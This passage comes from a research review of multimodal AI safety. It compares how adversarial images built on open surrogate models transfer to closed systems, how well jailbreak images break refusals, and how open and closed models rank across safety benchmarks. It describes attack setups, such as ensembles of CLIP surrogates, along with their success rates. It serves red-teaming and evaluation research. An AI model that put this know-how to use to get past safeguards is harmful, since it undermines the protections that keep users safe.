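| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 72.3% | 52.0% | 42.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 69.5% | 59.3% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.9% | 19.7% | 13.7% | 5.5% |
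| Gemini 2.5 | 63.0% | 41.0% | 31.0% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 43.8% | 25.7% | 19.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude 4.6 | 64.5% | 46.0% | 36.3% | 21.5% |
| Claude 4.7 | 70.2% | 51.3% | 38.8% | 23.5% |

At the same threshold, GPT-4o is clearly more vulnerable than GPT-5.4, but the size of the gap depends on the threshold. GPT-4o's rate is about twice GPT-5.4's at 0.5 and seven times as high at 0.8. Comparing rates at different thresholds can make the two systems look about equally vulnerable, as with GPT-4o's 39.5% at 0.8 and GPT-5.4's 36.9% at 0.5.

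Among the closed systems, GPT-4o had results close to those of the open model LLaVA-1.6, except at 0.6, and Claude 4.7 had results close to those of the open model Qwen2.5-VL. Nobody could have known this without testing the closed systems, and neither open model would have predicted GPT-5.4's results well.

Teams that used the same threshold have found similar success rates. For M-Attack-v2 on GPT-5.4 at a threshold of 0.5, Wang and colleagues found 36.9%, Yuan and colleagues 37.9% and Jia and colleagues 38.3%. Jia and colleagues counted a score of exactly 0.5 as a success, while the other two teams required a higher score, but this seems to have made little difference. All three teams used a language model to score the descriptions, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores are right.

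### LLaVA, Qwen and small GPT models on the same inputs

In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the same altered inputs to open and closed models. They took photographs with matching captions, altered each photograph slightly and replaced one word of its caption. They developed the attack on a surrogate model, ALBEF, an earlier open model that scores how well images and texts match. They then asked each model whether the text matched the image, and counted the attack as successful if the model answered "mismatch".

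The table shows the results of the best and worst of the four methods on each model, with about 5,000 image-text pairs per method.

| Model or system | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B (open) | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 70.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 72.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 72.4% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 34.6% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.5% | 22.7% |

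With the best method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was a good stand-in for the small GPT-4.1 models, but results from LLaVA-Mistral-7B overestimated their failure rate by more than 20 points. Neither open model came close to matching the small GPT-5 models.

LLaVA's high rate may be a poor measure of the attacks' effect. Ren and colleagues counted every "mismatch" answer, including any that a model would have given for the original photograph and caption. The choice of method changed the rate by 19 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 4 on LLaVA, as would happen if LLaVA tended to answer "mismatch" whatever the input.

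"Mismatch" can also be the correct answer. If the altered text says "cat" instead of "dog", a system that notices has understood both the picture and the text. In the researchers' tests of matching captions to photographs, altering only the text had a much larger effect than altering only the image. Attacks developed on ALBEF and tested on a version of CLIP succeeded 29.2% of the time when only the text was altered and 8.3% when only the image was. The results for the GPT models therefore don't measure how often those models misdescribed images, and they aren't comparable with the similarity scores.

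When Ren and colleagues tested the three earlier methods, the oldest, SGA, was the least successful on that version of CLIP but the most successful on Qwen2.5-VL and all the GPT models. Tests on small image-text matching models therefore ranked the methods wrongly for vision-language models, both open and closed.

### Changes between versions of closed systems

A newer version of a closed system isn't always harder to mislead. Jia and colleagues tested successive versions of closed systems from three companies, using the same 1,000 image pairs and a threshold of 0.5.

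| System | M-Attack-v2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 (three models) | 24.5–32.3% | 55.7–61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

With 1,000 pairs, a difference of less than about 4 points between two systems could be due to chance. The GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5 were more resistant than the versions before them, while the small rise for Gemini may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues found that all the stronger methods succeeded more often against Claude 4.7 than against Claude 4.6, and they warn that an update doesn't guarantee better resistance.

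Which version of a model is more vulnerable can also depend on the task. In Jia and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 was at least as vulnerable as GPT-5.4. When Ren and colleagues asked the two systems whether texts matched images, GPT-5.5 failed less often under all four attacks. Under the most effective attack, its failure rate was 45.2%, compared with 56.4% for GPT-5.4. A claim that one version is more robust than another should therefore specify the task.

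Attacks improve even when a system stays the same. On GPT-5.4, M-Attack (2025) had a success rate of 21.9%, and the new method had a success rate of 67.2%. A low rate for a closed system partly reflects the attacks available when researchers tested it, so it may not stay low.

### Harmful requests

The refusal tests gave a very different result. In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) compiled 1,445 harmful questions covering 11 kinds of prohibited content. They tested two published types of attack image developed on the open model MiniGPT-4, then used the safety classifier Llama Guard to identify harmful responses. The baseline is the rate of harmful responses without an attack.

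| Model or system | Baseline | First type of image | Second type of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (the surrogate) | 9.7% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 17.9% | 15.8% | 17.1% |
| Fuyu | 8.7% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| CogVLM | 7.0% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4V | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The images more than tripled the failure rate on MiniGPT-4 but had little effect on any other model. GPT-4V gave no harmful responses to 1,445 questions, so its true failure rate on such questions was probably below about 0.2%. This result applies only to gpt-4-vision-preview, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

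Chen and colleagues also tried images that had not been fitted to any model. These raised the failure rates of all five open models by 8 to 26 percentage points, but drew only one harmful response from GPT-4V. Anyone who tested only the open models would have greatly overestimated the threat these images posed to GPT-4V.

In *RedDiffuser*, Wang and Ma (2026) used a different kind of test and found some transfer to a closed system, Gemini. They gave models a picture and the beginning of an abusive sentence, and asked them to continue the sentence. A program called Detoxify scored the continuations for insults, threats and other toxic language. The pictures were ordinary-looking scenes chosen for their effect on LLaVA. Adding them increased the rate of unsafe responses by up to 10.7% on LLaVA, 5.1% on Gemini and 26.8% on a Llama vision model.

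The rise on Gemini is small, and a Gemini model helped produce the pictures, so the test wasn't fully independent. Continuing an offensive sentence is also different from giving dangerous instructions, so a system could do badly on this test and still refuse every request in Chen and colleagues' set.

Some papers do report high success rates on closed systems released in 2024. For example, *JailBound* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the image and text together succeeded in 57% to 75% of attempts against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these refusal results should be applied to GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 without new tests, since even the much simpler misdescription results changed considerably between versions.

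### Why misdescription transfers more easily

The misdescription results seem to conflict with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, who reported that attacks failed to transfer between open models. There are several possible explanations, some better supported than others.

The most basic difference is that causing a misdescription only requires changing what the image appears to show, while most refusal tests require the image to make the system answer a harmful request that is still in the text. Chen and colleagues give this as the main reason the attacks failed on GPT-4V, which could recognise the harmful question whatever the image showed.

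Results from reasoning modes fit this account. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with their own method. Switching reasoning on or off changed the rate of misdescription by less than 3 points on each system. They suggest that the image misleads the system before it begins to reason, so any further reasoning is based only on false information.

#### Shared image representations

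A second explanation is that different vision encoders represent the same objects in similar ways, so if several open encoders represent an image as a bus, a closed system probably does too. Yuan and colleagues' results support this. When they used one version of CLIP as a surrogate instead of three, their success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6. An image that misleads three encoders probably depends on something they share rather than on the peculiarities of one. Using more surrogates did not help in the same way with refusals, since Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed on other models even when developed on eight models at once.

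In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) made a preliminary comparison of encoders. They altered product photographs to make shopping assistants choose an expensive item when the user had asked for the cheapest. Success therefore meant a wrong choice of product, rather than a misdescription or a failed refusal. The attack succeeded in 82% of cases with CLIP, 52% with the related encoder EVA-CLIP, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT.

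The drop suggests that sharing an encoder helps attacks transfer, but the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. The 82% is also the success rate on an assistant whose underlying model was one of the surrogates, so the other figures may be lower both because the encoder changed and because the attacker had no direct access to those models. The benchmark also has only 200 scenarios, too few to distinguish the results for SigLIP from those for InternViT. Qian and Kang describe the figures as indicative and not definitive.

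The researchers also tested three closed systems, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The assistants chose the expensive item in 35% to 41% of cases when the photographs had been altered using two open models as surrogates, 9% to 13% when only one had been used, and 2% when the photographs were unaltered. The test was easier for the attacker than a real shop would be, because the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the layout of the page.

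Similar encoders can't fully explain the results. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the success rate on open models ranged from 28.0% for Gemma 3 to 87.1% for GLM-4.6V, and Gemma 3 was more resistant than any of the closed systems. Llama 3.2 Vision, which uses cross-attention, misdescribed 57.3% of the images, so the effect evidently doesn't depend on LLaVA's kind of connector. That may be why it transfers more widely than the refusal attacks. Outsiders can't check directly whether the undisclosed encoders in closed systems resemble CLIP.

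#### Scoring

Lenient scoring exaggerates the difference between the two outcomes but doesn't create it. Some transfer remains even when a system has to describe the target fairly closely. At a threshold of 0.8, Wang and colleagues' own method still succeeded on 17.7% of image pairs for GPT-5.4 and 54.3% for GPT-4o, while the weakest method they tested scored 0.0% on every closed system. M-Attack-v2 scored 5.5% on GPT-5.4, which could easily be mistaken for a failure to transfer.

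Success is harder to achieve on the refusal scores because Llama Guard has to classify the response as harmful, whereas a description can be partly wrong and still count as a success at 0.5. GPT-4V also started from a rate of zero, so an image that made its responses slightly less cautious might not have changed the score.

#### Filters around the closed model

Chen and colleagues suggest that input filters may have helped GPT-4V. A filter that screens text would block many harmful questions but let through "Describe this image", which could produce the observed difference between the two outcomes. Outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-4V's refusal rate came from filters.

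Chen and colleagues' images also had little or no effect on the open models LLaVA-1.5, Fuyu, Qwen-VL-Chat and CogVLM, and filters can't explain those failures. Whatever prevented transfer between MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 could also have protected GPT-4V, with or without a filter.

Compressing or smoothing the altered photographs before a closed system receives them does not reliably prevent misdescription either. Jia and colleagues tried six ways of processing the photographs, including JPEG compression. In tests with 100 image pairs, the attack's average success rate fell from 85.5% to between 58.7% and 80.3%, depending on the process.

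The different demands of the misdescription and refusal tests, and similarities between encoders, explain these results better than scoring or filters do. But the evidence is indirect, because the two sets of studies used different images and systems and were done in different years. If this explanation is right, sending one set of altered images to a single closed system should often change how it describes them but rarely whether it refuses.

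## Comparing open and closed models on the same safety benchmarks

Researchers give open and closed models the same benchmark requests and compare the results. Unlike the altered images in the transfer tests, these requests have not been fitted to any one model. Results can carry over from open to closed models in three separate ways: in level, if both kinds of model get similar scores; in ranking, if the order of the models on one benchmark holds on others; and in type of failure, if open and closed models go wrong in the same ways. For example, two models that each fail on 40% of requests match in level, but they may fail on different requests.

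In the comparisons published in 2026, closed models score somewhat higher on average than open ones, and the size of the gap depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Model rankings are unstable, and the types of failure are the findings that generalise best between open and closed models.

### The size of the gap

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) found a clear gap between closed and open models on SIUO, a new benchmark in which a harmless picture and a harmless text become dangerous together. One item pairs the view from a rooftop with a request for encouragement to explore new worlds, which together suggest a risk of suicide. Human raters judged the responses of 15 models to 167 items. GPT-4V did best, with 53.29% of its responses safe, and 13 of the 15 scored below 50%. The three best models were all closed and led the best open model by about 10 points. The paper's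 untested explanation is that developers of open models often give safety training only to the language part of the model.

The size of that lead depended on which items were used. With GPT-4V as the judge, GPT-4o scored 50.9% on the human-written items and the largest LLaVA model scored 40.7%. On 102 further items written with GPT-4o's help, they scored 55.9% and 54.9%. With so few items, either difference could be partly due to chance.

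A larger comparison is Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSight*. They tested 13 models on existing image benchmarks, including SIUO and MM-SafetyBench, a widely used set of harmful requests with images:

- The closed systems were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash.
- The open models were Qwen3-VL-235B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL3.5-241B, GLM-4.6V, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Scout, Kimi-VL and Ministral 3 14B.

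On image benchmarks, the average safety rate was 0.600 for closed systems and 0.545 for open models. On text benchmarks, the averages were almost equal, at 0.726 and 0.716. Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that adding images widens the gap, but some of the widening may come from a change in which open models were tested. The same five closed systems were tested on both sets of benchmarks, while Gemma 3 was the only open model tested on both. Llama 4 Scout and Kimi-VL, which were among the weakest on images, were not in the text comparison.

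The gap of 5.5 points is also small compared with the differences within each group. Individual models' scores ranged from about 0.38 to 0.71. The top tier contained the open Qwen3-VL and the closed GPT-5.2, and the closed Doubao shared the third tier with the open Gemma 3.

*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap using 3,801 image-text pairs. It tested 17 models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. Its overall score combines relevance, refusals and the avoidance of harmful content.

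| Model | Weights | Overall score | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning | closed | 86.24 | 11.87% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | open | 85.11 | 11.31% |
| o4-mini | closed | 84.78 | 15.32% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | open | 82.15 | 14.68% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | open | 77.33 | 19.83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning | closed | 75.55 | 34.42% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | open | 54.75 | 55.62% |

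Across all the models, closed systems averaged 79.8 and open ones 72.9. But Shi and colleagues list Kimi-VL as closed, although its weights are public. Moving its score of 66.33 to the open group widens the gap from 6.8 points to 9.7. Because reclassifying one model changes the gap by about 3 points, these averages are weak evidence for a general claim about open models.

Reasoning had a larger effect than openness in one case. The reasoning version of Llama 3.2 Vision scored 58.97, 23 points below the ordinary version. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the drop was only 4 points.

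### Old open models and new closed ones

Many comparisons set an open model from 2023 against a closed system released two years later. In *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested enough models to show how much this gap in release dates matters. Their benchmark, MM-SafetyBench++, takes harmful requests from six categories of MM-SafetyBench, gives them new images, and pairs each with a harmless request that differs as little as possible. For example, a question about evading taxes is paired with one about lawful tax planning.

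The table gives simple averages over the six categories for nine of the ten models. The tenth, GPT-5, had results broadly similar to GPT-5 Mini's.

| Model | Weights | Released | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | open | 2023 | 4.5% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | open | 2024 | 6.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | open | 2025 | 20.9% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | open | 2025 | 31.1% | 100% |
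| Qwen3-VL-8B | open | 2025 | 63.2% | 98% |
| GPT-4o Mini | closed | 2024 | 60.8% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 2025 | 25.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 2025 | 46.4% | 98% |
| GPT-5 Mini | closed | 2025 | 76.1% | 100% |

The gap between LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-5 Mini is 72 points, but the gap between Qwen3-VL-8B, which has about as many parameters as LLaVA-1.5, and GPT-5 Mini is only 13. By this measure, about four-fifths of the apparent difference between open and closed models is a difference between an old open model and a new one. Qwen3-VL-8B refused more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in five of the six categories, and less often than GPT-5 Mini in five of the six. It still answered nearly all the harmless requests, so it wasn't simply refusing more of everything.

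The four-fifths figure applies only to Qwen3-VL-8B. Using InternVL3.5-8B instead, which came out within a few months of it, would remove little more than a third of the gap. GPT-4o Mini is older than both Gemini systems but refused more harmful requests than either. Release date is mostly a proxy for other things that changed over time, such as how much safety training developers gave their models.

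Refusal rates also don't measure the quality of the answers, which a judge model scored from 0 to 5. On the harmless requests, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged between 2.6 and 2.8 in each category, below LLaVA-1.5's 3.0 to 3.3. GPT-5 Mini scored between 4.7 and 5.0, but it was also the judge.

### Safety training, size and filters

The same study has direct evidence that safety training can matter more than a model's age. Zhang, He and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, that had received extra safety training. Both refused every harmful request, a higher refusal rate than GPT-5 Mini's. However, they also answered fewer than 5% of the harmless requests, which made them useless as assistants.

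Newer models are not always safer. *SafeBench* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 open and six commercial models on 2,300 harmful requests with images. Five language models discussed each response before reaching a verdict. According to SafeBench's results page, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Chat scored 90.3 out of 100 for safety, while its successor, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 71.8.

SafeBench also produced the best-known exception to closed models' lead. The commercial models were ahead by 21 points on average, but Microsoft's Phi-3-Vision, a small open model with 4.2 billion parameters, scored 98.7, higher than at least four of the six commercial models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99.3, GPT-4o Mini 98.4, the two Gemini 1.5 models about 97 and GPT-4o 96.1. The results page attributes Phi's score to its carefully selected training data, but no experiment tested this.

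Phi-3-Vision's high score on SafeBench does not carry over to other benchmarks. In the tests by Lee, Kim and colleagues described earlier, attacks with images succeeded against Phi-3-Vision more than 90% of the time. The SafeBench requests may have been easy for a model to recognise as harmful, in which case a high score would be weak evidence of how it handles harder ones.

Size alone has a modest effect where researchers can isolate it. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL scored 77.3, 80.5 and 81.2 on MME-Safety at 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. InternVL2.5 scored 65.5, 72.7 and 71.0 at 8, 38 and 78 billion. Outside researchers cannot make this comparison for closed models whose sizes are undisclosed.

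Filters are harder to account for, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a filter blocked a request or the model itself refused it. OpenAI describes a monitor for its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5, that checks all text and images before generation and the finished picture afterwards. A vision-language product could have a similar monitor.

SIUO allows a rough estimate of how much input filters could contribute to a closed model's lead. The input filters offered with GPT-4V and Gemini rated about 95% and 96% of its items safe, so filters of this kind could have blocked only about 5% of the items, too few to explain a 10-point lead. But SIUO uses harmless-looking inputs on purpose, and filters could explain much more of the difference on a benchmark of openly harmful requests. The estimate also doesn't cover filters that check the answers.

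### Rankings that change with the benchmark

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) compared the same 17 models, eight closed and nine open, on several benchmarks. Its own benchmark has 8,187 pairs of real photographs and texts in 15 categories of harm, labelled by human annotators. The models had to classify each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe, not respond to the request. To allow comparison with older benchmarks, the researchers counted borderline pairs as safe. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of seven models classified correctly.

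| Model | Weights | MM-SafetyBench | VLSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | open | 95.7 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 93.9 | 48.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | open | 90.5 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | open | 74.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 54.4 | 81.6 |
| o1 | closed | 49.1 | 83.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | open | 12.6 | 70.0 |

The four most accurate models on MM-SafetyBench were the four least accurate on VLSU. Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is about −0.64, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. This is probably because every MM-SafetyBench item is harmful, so a model that labels nearly everything unsafe does well there but loses accuracy on VLSU, where two-thirds of the pairs count as safe.

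LLaVA-1.5 looks better than GPT-4o on VLSU because it tends to call pairs safe. A model that called every pair safe would be right 67% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5 was right 70% of the time. No open model clearly beat that baseline, while six closed reasoning systems scored 75% to 83%. However, the open models tested did not include Qwen3-VL, so their age may account for some of the difference.

Changing the instructions alone can reverse a ranking. In a separate test of refusals, Palaskar and colleagues gave the closed Gemini 1.5 and the open Qwen2.5-VL-32B the same requests under two different instructions.

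| Instruction | Gemini 1.5: unsafe requests refused | Qwen2.5-VL-32B: unsafe requests refused | Gemini 1.5: borderline requests refused | Qwen2.5-VL-32B: borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be harmless | 90.8% | 71.2% | 62.4% | 23.4% |
| Be helpful | 53.9% | 57.5% | 10.4% | 30.7% |

Gemini refused far more unsafe requests than Qwen when told to be harmless, but slightly fewer when told to be helpful. Neither model was safer under both instructions, and a paper that tested only one instruction would not have shown this.

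Some agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it appears because the benchmarks draw on the same datasets. Qwen3-VL-235B did very well in both *DeepSight* and *MME-Safety*, but Shi and colleagues built MME-Safety partly from 559 pairs taken from MM-SafetyBench and SIUO, which *DeepSight* also uses. The order of models changed more on a benchmark of newly written conversations. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B ranked sixth of 17 on MME-Safety but had the lowest safety score of 15 models in one of the conversation benchmark's two settings.

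### Failures that open and closed models share

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open and seven closed models on a benchmark of 30,080 samples, made up of three-turn conversations and questions about them. In the "escalation" setting, the user starts with harmless questions about a picture and gradually reveals a harmful purpose. In the "context-switch" setting, the user states a harmful purpose first and then asks questions that would be harmless on their own.

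Multiple-choice questions tested whether each model could identify the user's purpose. GPT-5 Mini, also one of the models tested, scored the models' own replies from 1 to 5 for safety in harmful conversations and for helpfulness in harmless ones. These are some of the results for escalation, which combine conversations that include images with text-only versions of the same conversations.

| Model | Weights | Harmful purpose identified | Safety | Helpfulness |
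|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | open | 24.6% | 2.48 | 3.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | open | 56.1% | 2.25 | 3.53 |
| o4-mini | closed | 51.1% | 2.61 | 3.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 62.7% | 2.45 | 3.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 74.8% | 3.40 | 3.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 82.7% | 4.32 | 3.45 |

The average safety score was 2.40 for open models and 3.35 for closed ones. Most of that difference comes from GPT-5.2 and three Claude models. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored about the same as the open models and failed in a similar way to Qwen3-VL-32B. When asked directly, all three identified the harmful purpose more than twice as often as LLaVA-1.6 did, but their replies in conversation were either barely safer or less safe, so a model can evidently recognise what a user wants and still help with it.

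Open and closed models also both fail by trading helpfulness for safety. In the context-switch setting, Qwen3-VL-32B's safety score rose to 3.57, but its helpfulness fell to 2.78. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4.00 for safety and 2.75 for helpfulness. In *DeepSight*, the two models that led on safety, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.2, refused too many harmless requests about socially sensitive pictures.

Open and closed models also both struggle to judge the safety of an image and a text together. On VLSU, five models correctly labelled about 90% of pairs in which the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe. When the image and text were each safe but the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. These figures measure how accurately models label danger, not how often they respond safely. In 34% of the errors, the model labelled the image and the text correctly on their own but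 mislabelled the combination. Three open and three closed models were tested on images alone, text alone and both together, and all six were least accurate on both together. GPT-4o's accuracy was 71.8% on images, 79.0% on text and 51.3% on the combination, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's was 65.2%, 60.3% and 49.4%.

Open and closed models can also be weakest in the same category of harm. On MM-SafetyBench++, five models refused sexual requests less often than any other kind: GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. GPT-5 Mini refused 34.9% of sexual requests and at least 77% of requests in every other category, so a researcher who had found this weakness in Qwen3-VL-8B would have been right to look for it in GPT-5 Mini.

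The severity of harmful responses seems to generalise less well from open to closed models. On MME-Safety, Qwen3-VL-235B and Claude 4 Sonnet gave harmful responses about equally often, but the judge rated the harm at an average of 61 out of 100 for Qwen and 48 for Claude. If Kimi-VL is counted as open, five of the six closed systems had a lower average severity than any open model. Benchmarks that report only the share of harmful responses would not show this difference.

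### Developers' own image-safety results

Developers also test their closed systems before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, which describes the model and its safety tests, includes image tests that combine pictures and text into requests the model should not fulfil. The score is the share of responses that are "not unsafe", and GPT-5.2 did about as well as its predecessors. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a third-party listing, gives scores between 93.5% and 100% for GPT-4o, o3 and two GPT-5 models across six categories. If those figures are right, the tests are too easy to distinguish the models well. The scores also can't be compared with results from public benchmarks that contain different requests.

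Outsiders can't repeat these tests, because OpenAI uses its own test items and grader. The GPT-5.2 card reports that when OpenAI's staff read the failures in the self-harm image test, they found that the grader had marked some acceptable responses as unsafe. They concluded that the model met the requirements for launch and left fixing the grader for later. Their conclusion may well be correct, but nobody outside the company can check the responses.

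OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and from people hired to find weaknesses. This result is not specific to images, and requests from real users are especially hard to publish. System cards can also change. OpenAI published this one on September 3 and revised its alignment section six days later, so citations should include the date.

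Anthropic and Google publish system cards, but outsiders can repeat an image-safety test reported in one only if the company releases the test items and the grading method. Without those, a card can show whether a company's new model did better than its last one on the company's own test, but not how it compares with Qwen3-VL or a competitor's system.

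## Whether the benchmarks and judges measure safety

A model can score well on a safety benchmark for reasons other than noticing the danger in a request and declining because of it. For example, the question may reveal the danger in the picture, the model may have misunderstood the request, the judge may have mislabelled the response, or the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. How much these problems matter depends on whether researchers are comparing versions of one model, different open models, or open models with closed systems.

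### Questions that give away the picture

Training a vision-language model on text-only safety examples can work as well on image benchmarks as training it on images and text together. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to visual leakage. For example, when a picture of gambling comes with a question about setting up an online gambling site, a model can refuse based on the question alone.

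To measure leakage, they had Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier that reads images, judge the items in four benchmarks with and without the pictures. (The SafeBench in the table is unrelated to the one by Ying and colleagues.)

| Benchmark | Unsafe with the picture | Unsafe both with and without the picture |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.8% | 54.4% |
| JailbreakV | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| HarmBench, items with images | 30.9% | 30.0% |
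| VLSafe | 91.4% | 91.1% |

The classifier flagged nearly all the same items from their text alone. But an item whose danger is only in the picture appears in neither column if the classifier misses it. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, yet the classifier flagged less than a third of its items, so the text in that benchmark may reveal the danger less often than the table suggests.

Hu and colleagues then built a benchmark without leakage in four steps:

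1. GPT-4o wrote harmful questions and matching picture descriptions from a list of dangerous objects and situations. Qwen2-VL-72B wrote further questions about pictures from existing datasets.
2. GPT-4o reworded the questions to sound harmless. It discarded any that still gave away the danger or had lost their meaning.
3. An image generator made pictures from the descriptions, and Qwen2-VL-72B checked that they matched.
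4. GPT-4o and the researchers removed mismatched and harmless pairs.

The finished benchmark, VLSBench, has 2,241 image-text pairs. One combines a picture of a suitcase that seems to contain contraband with a question about carrying things discreetly when travelling. A response counts as safe if it refuses or warns the user. The table shows the percentage of safe responses on two older benchmarks and on VLSBench.

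| Model | Safety training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none added | 50.6 | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | text examples | 96.4 | 99.6 | 14.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | image-and-text examples | 99.2 | 96.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | none added | 87.2 | 77.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | text examples | 98.8 | 99.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | image-and-text examples | 100 | 99.2 | 78.4 |

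On the older benchmarks, text-only training seemed to solve the problem for both models. On VLSBench, it barely helped LLaVA-1.5 but raised Qwen2-VL's score by 54 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that models need training on both images and text to handle requests that have no leakage. Their results support that conclusion much better for LLaVA-1.5 than for Qwen2-VL.

Like MM-SafetyBench, VLSBench has no harmless items, so a model can also score higher by being more cautious in general. After text-only training, most of Qwen2-VL's safe responses were warnings. A safety instruction in the prompt alone raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 6.6% to 44.5% on a subset of 500 pairs.

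Leakage is most misleading in comparisons between versions of one model, because it makes text-only training seem to protect against dangers in images. It can also exaggerate differences between open models. Before any added training, Qwen2-VL led LLaVA-1.5 by 37 points on SafeBench and by 7 on VLSBench. The effect on comparisons with closed systems is less clear, because the study tested those only on VLSBench. GPT-4o scored 21.4% there, Gemini 1.5 Pro 49.8% and the open Llama 3.2 Vision 26.3%. A closed system with thorough text-only safety training would probably score higher on leaky questions.

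Paired comparisons between a vision-language model and its original text model have to use questions whose text reveals the danger, since the text model never receives the picture. They therefore can't show whether the vision-language model recognises a danger that appears only in a picture.

### Models that are safe by accident

*MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 test prompts, written by hand, that cover 40 hazard categories. Each prompt pairs an ordinary photograph with a short text, such as a picture of bleach with "Should I drink all of this?" The danger is clear only from the two together, so the prompts avoid visual leakage.

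The researchers tested seven open and three closed models in August 2024, and two people labelled each of the 4,000 responses. The two labellers agreed on whether a response was safe 97.4% of the time. They labelled a safe response "safe by design" if the model advised against the action, refused, or discussed the risks, and "safe by accident" if it misread the prompt, asked what the user meant, only described the picture, or produced nonsense. For instance, when a user planned to eat the dishwasher tablets in a photograph, the open model xGen-MM replied that it had no information about what the user was going to eat.

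On average, 28.5% of the open models' responses were safe by accident. A model can therefore have a low rate of unsafe responses because it often fails to understand the prompts. One way to adjust for this is to leave out the accidental responses:

adjusted rate = unsafe / (unsafe + safe by design)

Idefics3, for example, looks safer than InternVL2 on the ordinary measure but less safe on the adjusted one, which counts only the prompts a model seemed to understand. Idefics3 gave 18 unsafe responses and 168 that were safe by accident, so its adjusted rate is 18 out of the remaining 232, or 7.8%. InternVL2 gave 23 unsafe responses and 51 that were safe by accident, so its adjusted rate is 23 out of 349, or 6.6%.

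| Model | Unsafe | Safe by accident | Unsafe, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| xGen-MM | 14.0% | 54.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.3% | 53.0% | 15.4% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 7.3% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 5.8% | 12.8% | 6.6% |
| Idefics3-8B | 4.5% | 42.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 5.5% | 1.1% |

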